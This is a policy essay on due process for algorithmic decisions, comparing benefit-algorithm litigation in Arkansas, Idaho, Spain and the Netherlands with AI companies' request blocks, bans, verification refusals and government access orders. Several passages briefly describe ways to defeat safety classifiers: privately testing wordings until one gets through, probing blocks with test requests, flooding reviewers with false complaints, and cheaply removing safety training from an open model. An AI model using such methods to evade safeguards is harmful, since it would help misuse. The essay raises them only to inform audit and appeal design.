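Arkansas argued that nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism. Its Department of Human Services also says that federal officials approved the new programme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had her care cut from 56 to 32 hours a week, although her condition had not improved. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) reports that neither she nor the assessor seemed to understand why.

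The people affected did not know about the algorithm until some of them sued. The algorithm fits on about 20 printed pages, so the main obstacle was that hardly anyone could interpret it. The official in charge and senior staff testified that they could not explain it and knew of nobody at the agency who could, according to *ARChoices*, a handout from Legal Aid of Arkansas, which brought the case. The agency also admitted losing the data it had used to set the hours for each group. It kept no regular count of the cuts, but a review in May 2016 found that 47 per cent of people on the programme, about 4,000, had lost hours. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, says in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that the agency had not projected the size of the cuts beforehand either.

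At the trial, De Liban asked Brant Fries, a professor who had helped design the system, to work out which group one plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, belonged in. The state's lawyer then admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation and promised to restore her hours. The software vendor had installed a version that ignored diabetes. The lawsuit also exposed a separate coding error involving cerebral palsy, which had given hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few. Fries later estimated that leaving out diabetes had disadvantaged about 19 per cent of beneficiaries, but he did not consider it an error because New York used the same version.

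After the federal judge ruled for the plaintiffs, the state improved its notices and brought the algorithm back. In a second case, *Ledgerwood*, the plaintiffs alleged that their hours had fallen by an average of 43 per cent. The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the cuts in 2017 and did not make the plaintiffs go through the agency's appeals first (Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*). In May 2018 a judge barred the algorithm because the state had adopted it without adequate public notice. The agency proposed an emergency rule to allow it again, and a legislative committee approved the rule the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

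Fries leads interRAI, the research group that designed the Arkansas system. After Nebraska adopted an interRAI assessment tool, nearly 900 people with developmental disabilities had their funding cut, according to an NBC News report summarised in KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026).

### Idaho: a trade secret in a spreadsheet

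Idaho used a formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When some budgets fell by more than 30 per cent, a lawyer asked the state to explain its calculations, and it replied that they were a trade secret. The lawyer describes what followed in Eppink (2023), *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink*. Thirteen people sued in 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and within weeks a federal court ordered the state to disclose the formula. It was in the hidden cells of an Excel spreadsheet. Each official who testified pointed to a colleague who could supposedly explain it.

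With the formula and the data behind it, the plaintiffs' experts could test how the state had built the tool. The state had started with 3,512 people's records but used only 733, because many of the others were wrong or incomplete. One of the discarded records gave one person a budget of $24 million. The state had never checked how many people received too little. In 2016 the court held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating due process (US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016)).

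Idaho was also withholding the booklet that assessors used to score each person's abilities. People could look at it but not copy it or use it at an appeal hearing. Its publisher feared that it would lose sales and that people would learn which answers to give, much as an AI company might fear that attackers would learn to pass its checks. The court applied the *Mathews* test and decided that the risk of wrongful cuts outweighed these concerns. The state could protect the publisher by disclosing only the relevant pages, under a court order restricting their use. The parties separately proposed a settlement that would let the public inspect the state's budget formulas.

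The same dispute arose when Idaho chose a replacement tool. The new tool's publisher sold the manual on its website for $130 but refused to let people appealing a budget cut see it. In August 2023 the US District Court for the District of Idaho rejected the state's request to withhold the manual (*Memorandum Decision and Order (Dkt. 577)*, 2023). The court suggested that if the parties could not agree on conditions for disclosure, independent assessors with access to the manual could help people challenge their scores and testify for them.

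By then the publisher had ended its contract with the state's assessment company. The court confirmed its ruling in March 2024, but Idaho was still choosing another tool in September 2025, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). Reaching the original settlement had taken Eppink's team more than 2,000 hours of legal work and $40,000 in expert fees. An AI company that uses an outside contractor for identity checks or risk scores could avoid this by writing auditors' access into the contract before it starts refusing people.

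### Spain and the Netherlands: publish the code, or let a regulator inspect it?

BOSCO is a Spanish government program that checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for its source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council ordered the government to release the technical specification and test results but allowed it to withhold the code as intellectual property. Using the material it obtained, Civio reported that BOSCO was refusing some people who qualified, including some widows on pensions.

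Two lower courts also refused to order the code's release, and the government argued that publishing it would expose the system to attack. In September 2025 the Spanish Supreme Court ruled for Civio. It held that neither intellectual property nor security automatically outweighed the public's right to know how the state applies the law. The state was not selling the program, and outside scrutiny could help find its weaknesses. But Civio had found errors before it won access to the code, so a good specification and honestly reported test results can reveal a lot even without the code.

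Starting in 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit claims staff should check. It did not tell parents why it had selected their claims. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff checking the claims also received no explanation of why a claim had scored high. Some parents who asked for their files got pages that officials had largely blacked out.

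The Dutch data protection authority had legal powers to investigate, so it could examine the system without publishing it. In July 2020 it reported that the model had used whether someone was a Dutch citizen as an indicator of risk, which was unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. The model was only part of the scandal, since officials also made parents repay whole years of benefits over small mistakes.

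For AI access decisions, the Dutch approach is safer than the Spanish one. BOSCO applies public rules to facts about a household, and knowing the code does not change those facts. But someone with a copy of a biology classifier could privately test millions of wordings until one got through. A regulator or auditor could inspect the classifier in confidence and publish only its findings. It would need to see the records themselves. The Ombudsman who investigated Robodebt relied on the departments' explanations and missed the legal fault.

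An auditor also needs to compare the written rule with the code that implements it. *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?* (Gules-Guctas) analysed 71 American court dockets and traced departures from the law to faults in translating legal requirements into code.

### Why complaints cannot replace a random sample

In Arkansas, only nine of 196 people who appealed during one period won, mostly on procedural grounds. From those results, an official could have concluded that more than 95 per cent of the decisions were right, even though a coding error was affecting hundreds of people. Officials suggested in emails described by Lecher that people who had not appealed had given up their right to challenge the error. One official eventually argued for compensating them. De Liban pointed out that people could hardly have appealed over a software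 fault the agency itself had not noticed. Even a successful appeal leaves the algorithm unchanged for everyone else, according to Tech Policy Press.

Complaints can also make a system look worse than it is. Idaho staff once raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered, but state officials estimated that only 10 to 15 per cent of all budgets were too low. Both figures could be right, because people with inadequate budgets had more reason to ask for a review. The state could have checked a random sample of all budgets to find out how many were too low.

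If an auditor examines 300 randomly chosen bans that nobody appealed and finds them all justified, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate among unappealed bans is below about 1 per cent. If the true share of wrong bans is *p*, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three.

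Users did not appeal about 11 million of Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026, so even 1 per cent of those bans could affect many people.

| Bans sampled, with none wrong | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong bans this would allow among 11 million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 110,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 11,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,100 |

A sample of 300 would still almost certainly expose a failure on the scale of Michigan's, and it would also detect much smaller problems. If the auditor found 15 wrong bans, the true rate would probably be between 3 and 8 per cent, or roughly 330,000 to 880,000 accounts.

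But a sample drawn from all bans could miss the people who matter most here. If 10,000 of the 11 million bans were for suspected hacking, a sample of 300 would probably contain none of them. The auditor should take a separate sample for each ground and choose the cases, because a company could pick its best ones. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every wrong ban. If the auditor recognises only 80 per cent of them, finding none in a sample of 300 is compatible with an error rate of up to 1.25 per cent.

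The same method works for blocked requests and refused applications. A sample of blocked requests shows what share of blocks are mistakes. To find harmful requests that the classifier missed, auditors need to sample the requests it let through. Because harmful requests are rare, a random sample would contain very few, so auditors also need to test the safeguards with harmful requests of their own.

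### What do outsiders check now?

Government testing has concentrated on harm that safeguards fail to catch. Anthropic says researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June 2026 shutdown. The company has since promised government evaluators earlier access to its models and their safeguards, along with staff to help test them.

It has also proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, based on how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic is creating a team to watch for reports around the clock and has opened a channel for researchers to submit possible jailbreaks. The scale does not cover the harmless requests that a fix might block. The government had pressed for the June fix, which blocked more routine coding requests,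 so its evaluators had good reason to measure how many harmless requests it blocked too.

The main outside measurements of wrongful blocks come from benchmark and exam questions, which poorly represent a virologist's daily work. A better test would use ordinary requests from working biologists and security researchers, collected with their consent, and report the share blocked in each field. Evaluators who already have early access to the safeguards could run it alongside their attack tests. They would need to keep the requests secret, or a company could train its classifier to allow those requests in particular.

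Companies can run such tests themselves, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders find internal audits less credible and rarely see the results. Current law does little to change this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A company can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

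Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators assess their most capable models, with some exceptions, and to keep key documents for at least ten years. They also agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models. The chapter concerns large-scale risks, so the evaluators mainly look for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Neither SB 53 nor the code requires a company to measure how often it blocks legitimate users.

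The Digital Services Act comes closer, because Article 15 requires online services to report on their content moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. But Article 15 covers only the parts of an AI service that fall within the Act, and it does not require a company to base its error rate on a random sample, so a company could count only successful appeals as errors.

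### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

Records of access decisions can be sensitive. A blocked request might contain unpublished research or a client's security flaws, and a refused application may include a passport. Storing all these records for years would create a valuable target for hackers, but deleting them quickly would destroy the evidence needed for an appeal.

If Anthropic kept nothing beyond its default 30 days for Mythos data, a user who contested a ban six weeks later could be asked to explain requests that neither side could still read. A company could solve this by keeping the material behind each refusal until the appeal deadline has passed and deleting everything else on schedule. For audits, it could keep only a random sample of each day's cases for longer, since a few thousand protected records would be much less of a privacy risk than millions.

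Some customers do not want Anthropic to store anything. The Cyber Verification Program normally requires data retention, but Anthropic lets organisations use it without retention if they already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos. Anthropic could still record the classifier's version, threshold and score, and the rule it applied. An auditor could then see how often the classifier stopped these customers, but not whether it was right to stop them.

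Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. A customer that disputed a block could then show the original request to a reviewer. Anthropic could keep a hash of the request, a short digital fingerprint that would no longer match the text if anyone edited it. But a hash cannot restore a deleted request, so customers could still destroy evidence of misuse.

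Random sampling is also harder when customers control the storage, because an organisation with something to hide could refuse to open its files and bias the sample. Anthropic could require customers to accept occasional inspections in return for this control. An independent auditor could read the selected requests on the customer's systems and tell Anthropic only which decisions were wrong, so a firm would not have to show Anthropic its clients' security flaws.

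## How much procedure does each kind of refusal need?

A chemist whose question goes to a weaker model loses a few minutes, while a security firm that loses its approved access may lose its clients. The three *Mathews* factors help compare such cases: what the person loses, how likely a mistake is and whether another safeguard would catch it, and what burden that safeguard would place on everyone else. For AI access, that burden must include harm to strangers when a safeguard lets a dangerous person in.

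Suppose a new safeguard corrects *w* wrongful refusals, each of which would have cost someone *L*. It costs *C* to run, and it lets in *g* more dangerous users, each of whom does *D* of harm on average. The safeguard is worth adding if

*w* × *L* > *C* + *g* × *D*.

Safeguards differ most in *g*. Telling people which rule they broke lets in almost nobody. A review lets in a dangerous person only if the reviewer makes a mistake, whereas interim access gives every dangerous person who appeals access until their review ends. A very large *D* is therefore a good reason to withhold interim access, but a much weaker reason to withhold an explanation.

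A procedure can be worth having even if no court can impose it, because a company that turns away the wrong people loses their business, and the public loses the defensive work they would have done. AI companies can object that nobody is entitled to use their models, so there is nothing to weigh. Under American law they are mostly right about entitlement, which determines whether a court can impose a procedure. The question did not arise in *Mathews* because the government conceded that Eldridge had a property interest in his benefits.

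The objection does justify treating existing members better than applicants, since members have arranged their work around access the company gave them. Mark and Scher suggest that government licences for AI developers should lapse unless renewed, so that no developer is entitled to one indefinitely. A company could also let users' approval lapse unless renewed, if it told them the expiry date in advance.

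### Request blocks

Letting users appeal every block by Fable's classifier individually would achieve little. When the classifier stops a request, the user usually gets an answer from Opus, and can also reword the question or try another company's model. Anthropic makes its safeguards in virology and drug design "intentionally broad", so mistaken blocks are common there. A human reviewer would often find that the classifier had worked as designed, and would finish long after the user had moved on. A wrongly released answer might give a weapon-maker the step they were missing, and nobody could take it back.

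The calculation changes for people whom the classifier stops every day. Powell (1976) wrote in *Mathews v. Eldridge* that procedure should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Virologists are rare exceptions among Fable users but the ordinary case in a programme for life scientists. A block on an approved member is also more likely to be a mistake, because the company has already checked who the person is.

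In a letter to a verified cybersecurity user, Anthropic (2026) offers a form for reporting a suspected false positive and promises that its team will review the specific block. Ransomware development stays blocked whatever the user's status. OpenAI also invites Daybreak members to contact support if it blocks a clearly defensive request, but asks them not to send exploit targets or confidential client data unless staff tell them to. This protects the clients, but a reviewer who cannot see the target may struggle to tell an authorised test from an attack.

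Attackers can already find out what the classifier blocks within seconds by sending test requests. Escalating through these forms would take longer and require the company to have checked their identity. The greater risk is that attackers submit many false complaints to persuade staff to loosen the classifier. A specialist should therefore read the disputed requests before anyone uses them as training data, and the company should repeat its attack tests on the retrained classifier.

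### Account bans

A banned person loses every use of the account, including harmless ones, but can often move to a competitor. This is much less serious than losing the money for food and rent, so a company has little reason to hold a *Goldberg* hearing before each ban. Eldridge lost his case partly because the Court considered his loss less serious too, but he still had more procedure than a banned user gets. He could reply to the agency's reasons before his payments stopped, and afterwards he could have asked for reconsideration, a hearing before an administrative law judge and finally a review in court.

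A driving licence is a closer comparison than a benefit, because people also use it to work. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia suspended the licences of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they put up money to cover possible damages. The Supreme Court held that the state first had to decide whether there was a reasonable possibility that the driver was liable. Mark and Scher note that the Court later let states suspend licences without a prior hearing when drivers refused an alcohol test.

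A driver's refusal to take an alcohol test is easy to establish, and a drunk driver is an immediate danger. When a user is banned for refusing an identity check, the refusal is also easy to establish, but it doesn't necessarily point to an immediate danger. Banning someone because of "a large number of signals" is more like suspending a driver's license before asking who caused the accident.

The reason for a ban should also determine which extra safeguard a company adds. If the company doubts a user's age or location, it can ask for a document before acting, which would catch mistakes about travellers and expatriates at little risk to anyone. If it suspects hacking, a reviewer can read the flagged requests before the ban becomes permanent. In the meantime, the company can limit the account to a weaker model or, in serious cases, suspend it. This review would help a security researcher whose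 flagged requests were harmless but fell inside the safety margin.

### What would it cost to hear every appeal?

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* counts 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. At 15 minutes each, they would take 99,500 hours, or about 110 full-time reviewers. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, the total is about $6 million, or $15 an appeal. Divided among the 42,000 bans that Anthropic overturned, it comes to $142 each. If few of the restored users are dangerous, the reviews are worth their cost as long as each wrongful ban would have cost its victim more than $142 on average. A professional could lose that much in a morning. (The 15 minutes and the hourly cost are assumptions.)

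| Arrangement | Hours in six months | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes on every appeal | 99,500 | 110 |
| 5 minutes on 90% of appeals, an hour on the other 10% | 69,650 | 77 |
| 15 minutes on every ban before it takes effect | 2,850,000 | 3,150 |

Volume is therefore a good reason not to have a person check every ban in advance, particularly when many of the accounts are probably fake, but it does little to justify leaving appeals unread.

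The second arrangement sorts appeals by what is at stake. It needs fewer staff than treating all appeals alike, and it gives the most serious cases an hour each instead of 15 minutes. Its advantage grows when staff are short. If 55 reviewers spent 15 minutes on every appeal, about 199,000 would still be unread after six months, including many serious ones. If the same reviewers took the serious cases first, all 39,800 would get an hour, and about 239,000 lesser appeals would wait. More people would wait, but they would have less to lose. Powell counted the length of a wrongful loss as part of its harm.

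Deciding which cases are serious is difficult. If appellants rate their own, many will claim an emergency. If the company goes by how much they pay, students will wait behind corporations. It could instead use facts it already holds, such as whether it banned the user for alleged misuse or only for apparently being in the wrong location, and whether a working service depended on the account. It should also give a random 1 per cent of the less serious appeals an hour's review, to find out what reviewers miss in five minutes.

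Spammers could swamp any of these arrangements with appeals written by AI. A small fee that the company refunds to anyone who wins, like the one Appeals Centre Europe charges, would discourage this at little cost to honest users.

### Verification refusals and withdrawals

A refused applicant keeps the ordinary account and can apply to a competitor's programme, but someone who loses approval may also lose work already under way. In a forum post, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user describes having approved access for more than a month before OpenAI removed it because of a technical fault of its own. The user reapplied as instructed, and OpenAI found them ineligible. Staff said they could not restore the earlier approval or change the new decision, which they called a "definitive eligibility result".

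The account is unverified, and OpenAI may have had a good reason for its second decision. But one reviewer with the old and new files and the power to choose between them could have settled the matter.

Here the danger of a wrongful grant is greatest, because the company would be removing safeguards from a capable model. Suppose 1,000 refused biologists ask for a review and one of them is dangerous. Reviewers correctly admit 200, who each gain $10,000 worth of work, and have a 1 per cent chance of admitting the dangerous one. The reviews then gain $2 million and add 0.01 dangerous users on average. Leaving aside the cost of the reviewers, they are worth having only if a dangerous user does less than $200 million of harm on average. (These figures are invented.)

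A pandemic would cost far more than that, but most people who wanted to cause one would fail even with help. If the damage was $1 trillion and one in 10,000 attempts succeeded, the average harm per attempt would be $100 million, and the reviews would still be worthwhile. They would not be worthwhile if one in 1,000 succeeded, because the average harm would then be $1 billion. Nobody knows the true success rate, so a company cannot rule out the catastrophe argument by calculation.

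A provider can limit what a reviewer may grant. *BioTIER (2026)*, which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, recommends that models refuse requests in the most dangerous category from nearly everyone. Verified scientists under institutional oversight could get help with dual-use work, but restrictions on the most dangerous pathogens would remain. The paper acknowledges that this system is hard to run because members can share their logins and an identity check does not establish intent. Still, if reviewers cannot release the most dangerous material by mistake, they can safely correct many more refusals.

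The risk of catastrophe is an argument against the original approvals as well as against reviewing refusals. A company that approves strangers based on their application forms already accepts some risk of admitting the wrong person. It can apply a stricter standard when it reviews refusals, because dangerous people may be more common among the applicants it refused. But if no review is safe enough, the original approvals probably weren't safe enough either.

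Critics of strict controls have the opposite worry, that legitimate users will switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That could leave the public less safe, because developers can't control downloaded copies. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama models with less than $200 of computing. A refusal protects the public only to the extent that open models are worse at the dangerous task.

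That is a reason to correct wrongful refusals quickly, not to admit everyone. It is also hard to know how many refused users switch to open models. One applicant in the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* wrote that only the refusal was stopping them from buying a larger OpenAI plan, and in the meantime they used Anthropic's coding tool, which relies on a hosted model with its own safeguards rather than an open model.

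### Government access orders

A government order can take a model from everyone at once. When the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, according to Fortune (2026). Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that some of them could keep using Mythos Preview, an experimental version. Anthropic's other models also remained available. Most users therefore lost only the best models, but nobody could keep access to those by proving themselves harmless.

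The dispute was about a weakness in the model, so a hearing for each user would not have helped. The missing safeguard was a written case that Anthropic could answer and someone independent could check. One such exchange might have protected every user, which makes *w* very large and the cost per person tiny. If the danger is urgent, officials can hold the exchange after the shutdown, so the extra risk is small too.

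Powell gave "substantial weight" to the good-faith views of the people Congress had put in charge of benefits, and officials could argue that courts should likewise trust their judgement on security. But Powell said this was especially appropriate because claimants could get a hearing and then go to court before the decision became final. Fable 5's users had no hearing, and export law leaves the courts very little to review.

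Mark and Scher similarly expect courts to require a hearing before the government revokes an AI developer's licence, except in an emergency, when officials could act first if they had evidence of the danger. They also advise regulators to document their reasons for treating one developer differently from another, because the Constitution forbids irrational discrimination even against a single company.

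### Requirements for each kind of decision

In the table below, "law" means an existing legal rule supports the entry in at least some places, and "analogy" means a comparable scheme already works this way. "Practice" means an AI company or the government has done it without a clear duty to, and "proposal" means the entry has no direct precedent.

| Decision | Notice | Time limit | Reviewer | Interim access | Audit |
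|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request block with fallback | at once, on screen (practice) | none for a single block; monthly review of complaints (proposal) | staff, for verified users only (practice) | a weaker model (practice) | random sample of blocks in each field (proposal) |
| Account ban | the rule, the facts and how to reply (law) | ten days (analogy) | a person who can restore the account (law) | full if only age or location is in doubt (analogy); otherwise reduced or none (proposal) | random sample for each ground (proposal) |
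| Verification refusal | the unmet requirement, or a statement that the company is withholding it (analogy) | 30 days (proposal) | someone who can correct the record and the result (analogy) | the ordinary account and any lower tier (practice) | random sample of refusals and approvals (proposal) |
| Verification withdrawal | in advance, unless the danger is urgent (analogy) | ten days (analogy) | someone who took no part in the withdrawal (analogy) | full if the company was at fault; otherwise ordinary safeguards (proposal) | search for others affected by the same fault (proposal) |
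| Government access order | unclassified reasons, sent with the order (law) | seven days for the company to reply; order lapses after 30 days unless renewed (proposal) | a court that can see the secret evidence (analogy) | older models, and exemptions for trusted defenders (practice) | published reasons and a report to Congress (proposal) |

The legal entries are narrower than they look. The entries for account bans are based on the EU's Digital Services Act and the GDPR, which cover only some bans. The entry for government orders is based on *Ralls*, which no court has yet applied to an export order against an AI model.

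The analogies are also imperfect. The ten-day limit matches the average time for American airport PreCheck corrections, but a suspected intrusion could take longer to investigate. Allowing access to continue during a dispute over location follows Britain's revised Child Benefit checks. The advance notice comes from British bank account closures, but their 90-day period would be too long for a member who might be misusing a hacking model. American appeals over access to dangerous pathogens are the best precedent for reviewing a refusal without granting access in the meantime.

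### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators want to protect access to computing by limiting the government instead of regulating companies. Montana's governor signed the first such law in April 2025. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), government restrictions on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The preamble to the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* acknowledges that some powerful computing could pose a high risk to public health and safety.

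Support for right-to-compute laws comes mostly from free-market groups. State Policy Network's *Right to Compute Explained* argues that these laws make regulators justify restrictions while keeping focused rules for AI in critical infrastructure. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, includes a model act in its toolkit (ALEC 2026). The Center for Data Innovation's *How some states are resisting unnecessary AI regulations* (2025) recommends Montana's approach to other states, although it still supports a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Kendall Cotton, who runs Montana's Frontier Institute, discusses the case for Montana's act on the *Scaling Laws* podcast (Frazier and Cotton 2026).

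In New Hampshire, a legislator, Ammon, proposed a right-to-compute constitutional amendment as a "conversation starter". Cobb, a campaigner who worked on the idea, told Pluribus News that people should be free to act until they violate someone else's rights, and that laws already prohibit harm. The amendment died on a voice vote on 7 January 2026, according to LegiScan's *NH CACR6* (2025). But in May, New Hampshire was still debating two right-to-compute bills, and Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia had others (Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026)). Leslie Zellers, a lawyer at a group that defends local governments' powers, objected that no right is absolute, and gave the ban on indoor smoking as an example.

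Montana's law would not help a researcher whom OpenAI or Anthropic refused, because it restricts only government actions. It would not have stopped the June order either, since a state cannot limit federal export controls. It might even hinder fairer procedure. If a state required AI companies to explain their bans, a company could argue that the requirement restricted its use of its own computers. A notice requirement would probably survive that argument, but the company could make the state defend it in court.

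### Statutory licensing

Licensing would give the government a larger role. Mark and Scher consider it a sound way to keep dangerous models off the market, and compare it to the approval of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. Developers would have to show that a model was safe before training or releasing it. Licensing could settle disputes like the one over Fable 5 before customers came to depend on the model, but the license would apply to the developer, who would still choose the model's users.

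Toh and Jain propose that public bodies set the terms for users as well. Their lowest tier covers models for learning, which people could use anonymously. The middle tier, for research and development, would add identity checks and monitoring as models became more capable. Frontier models would be available only to vetted organisations, with full logging. Each model would go into the highest tier required by any one of its capability, autonomy, field of use or safety record. Public criteria would make refusals easier to predict and contest, but an independent virologist would still be excluded from the top tier, as they are from several company programmes today.

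If a public body made these decisions, the Constitution would apply to them, and an applicant's procedural rights would depend heavily on the wording of the statute. Under *Roth*, a law that said the regulator "shall" admit every applicant who met fixed criteria could give a qualified applicant an entitlement to access, and therefore a claim to notice and a hearing. If the law said only that the regulator "may" admit them, the applicant would probably have no such entitlement.
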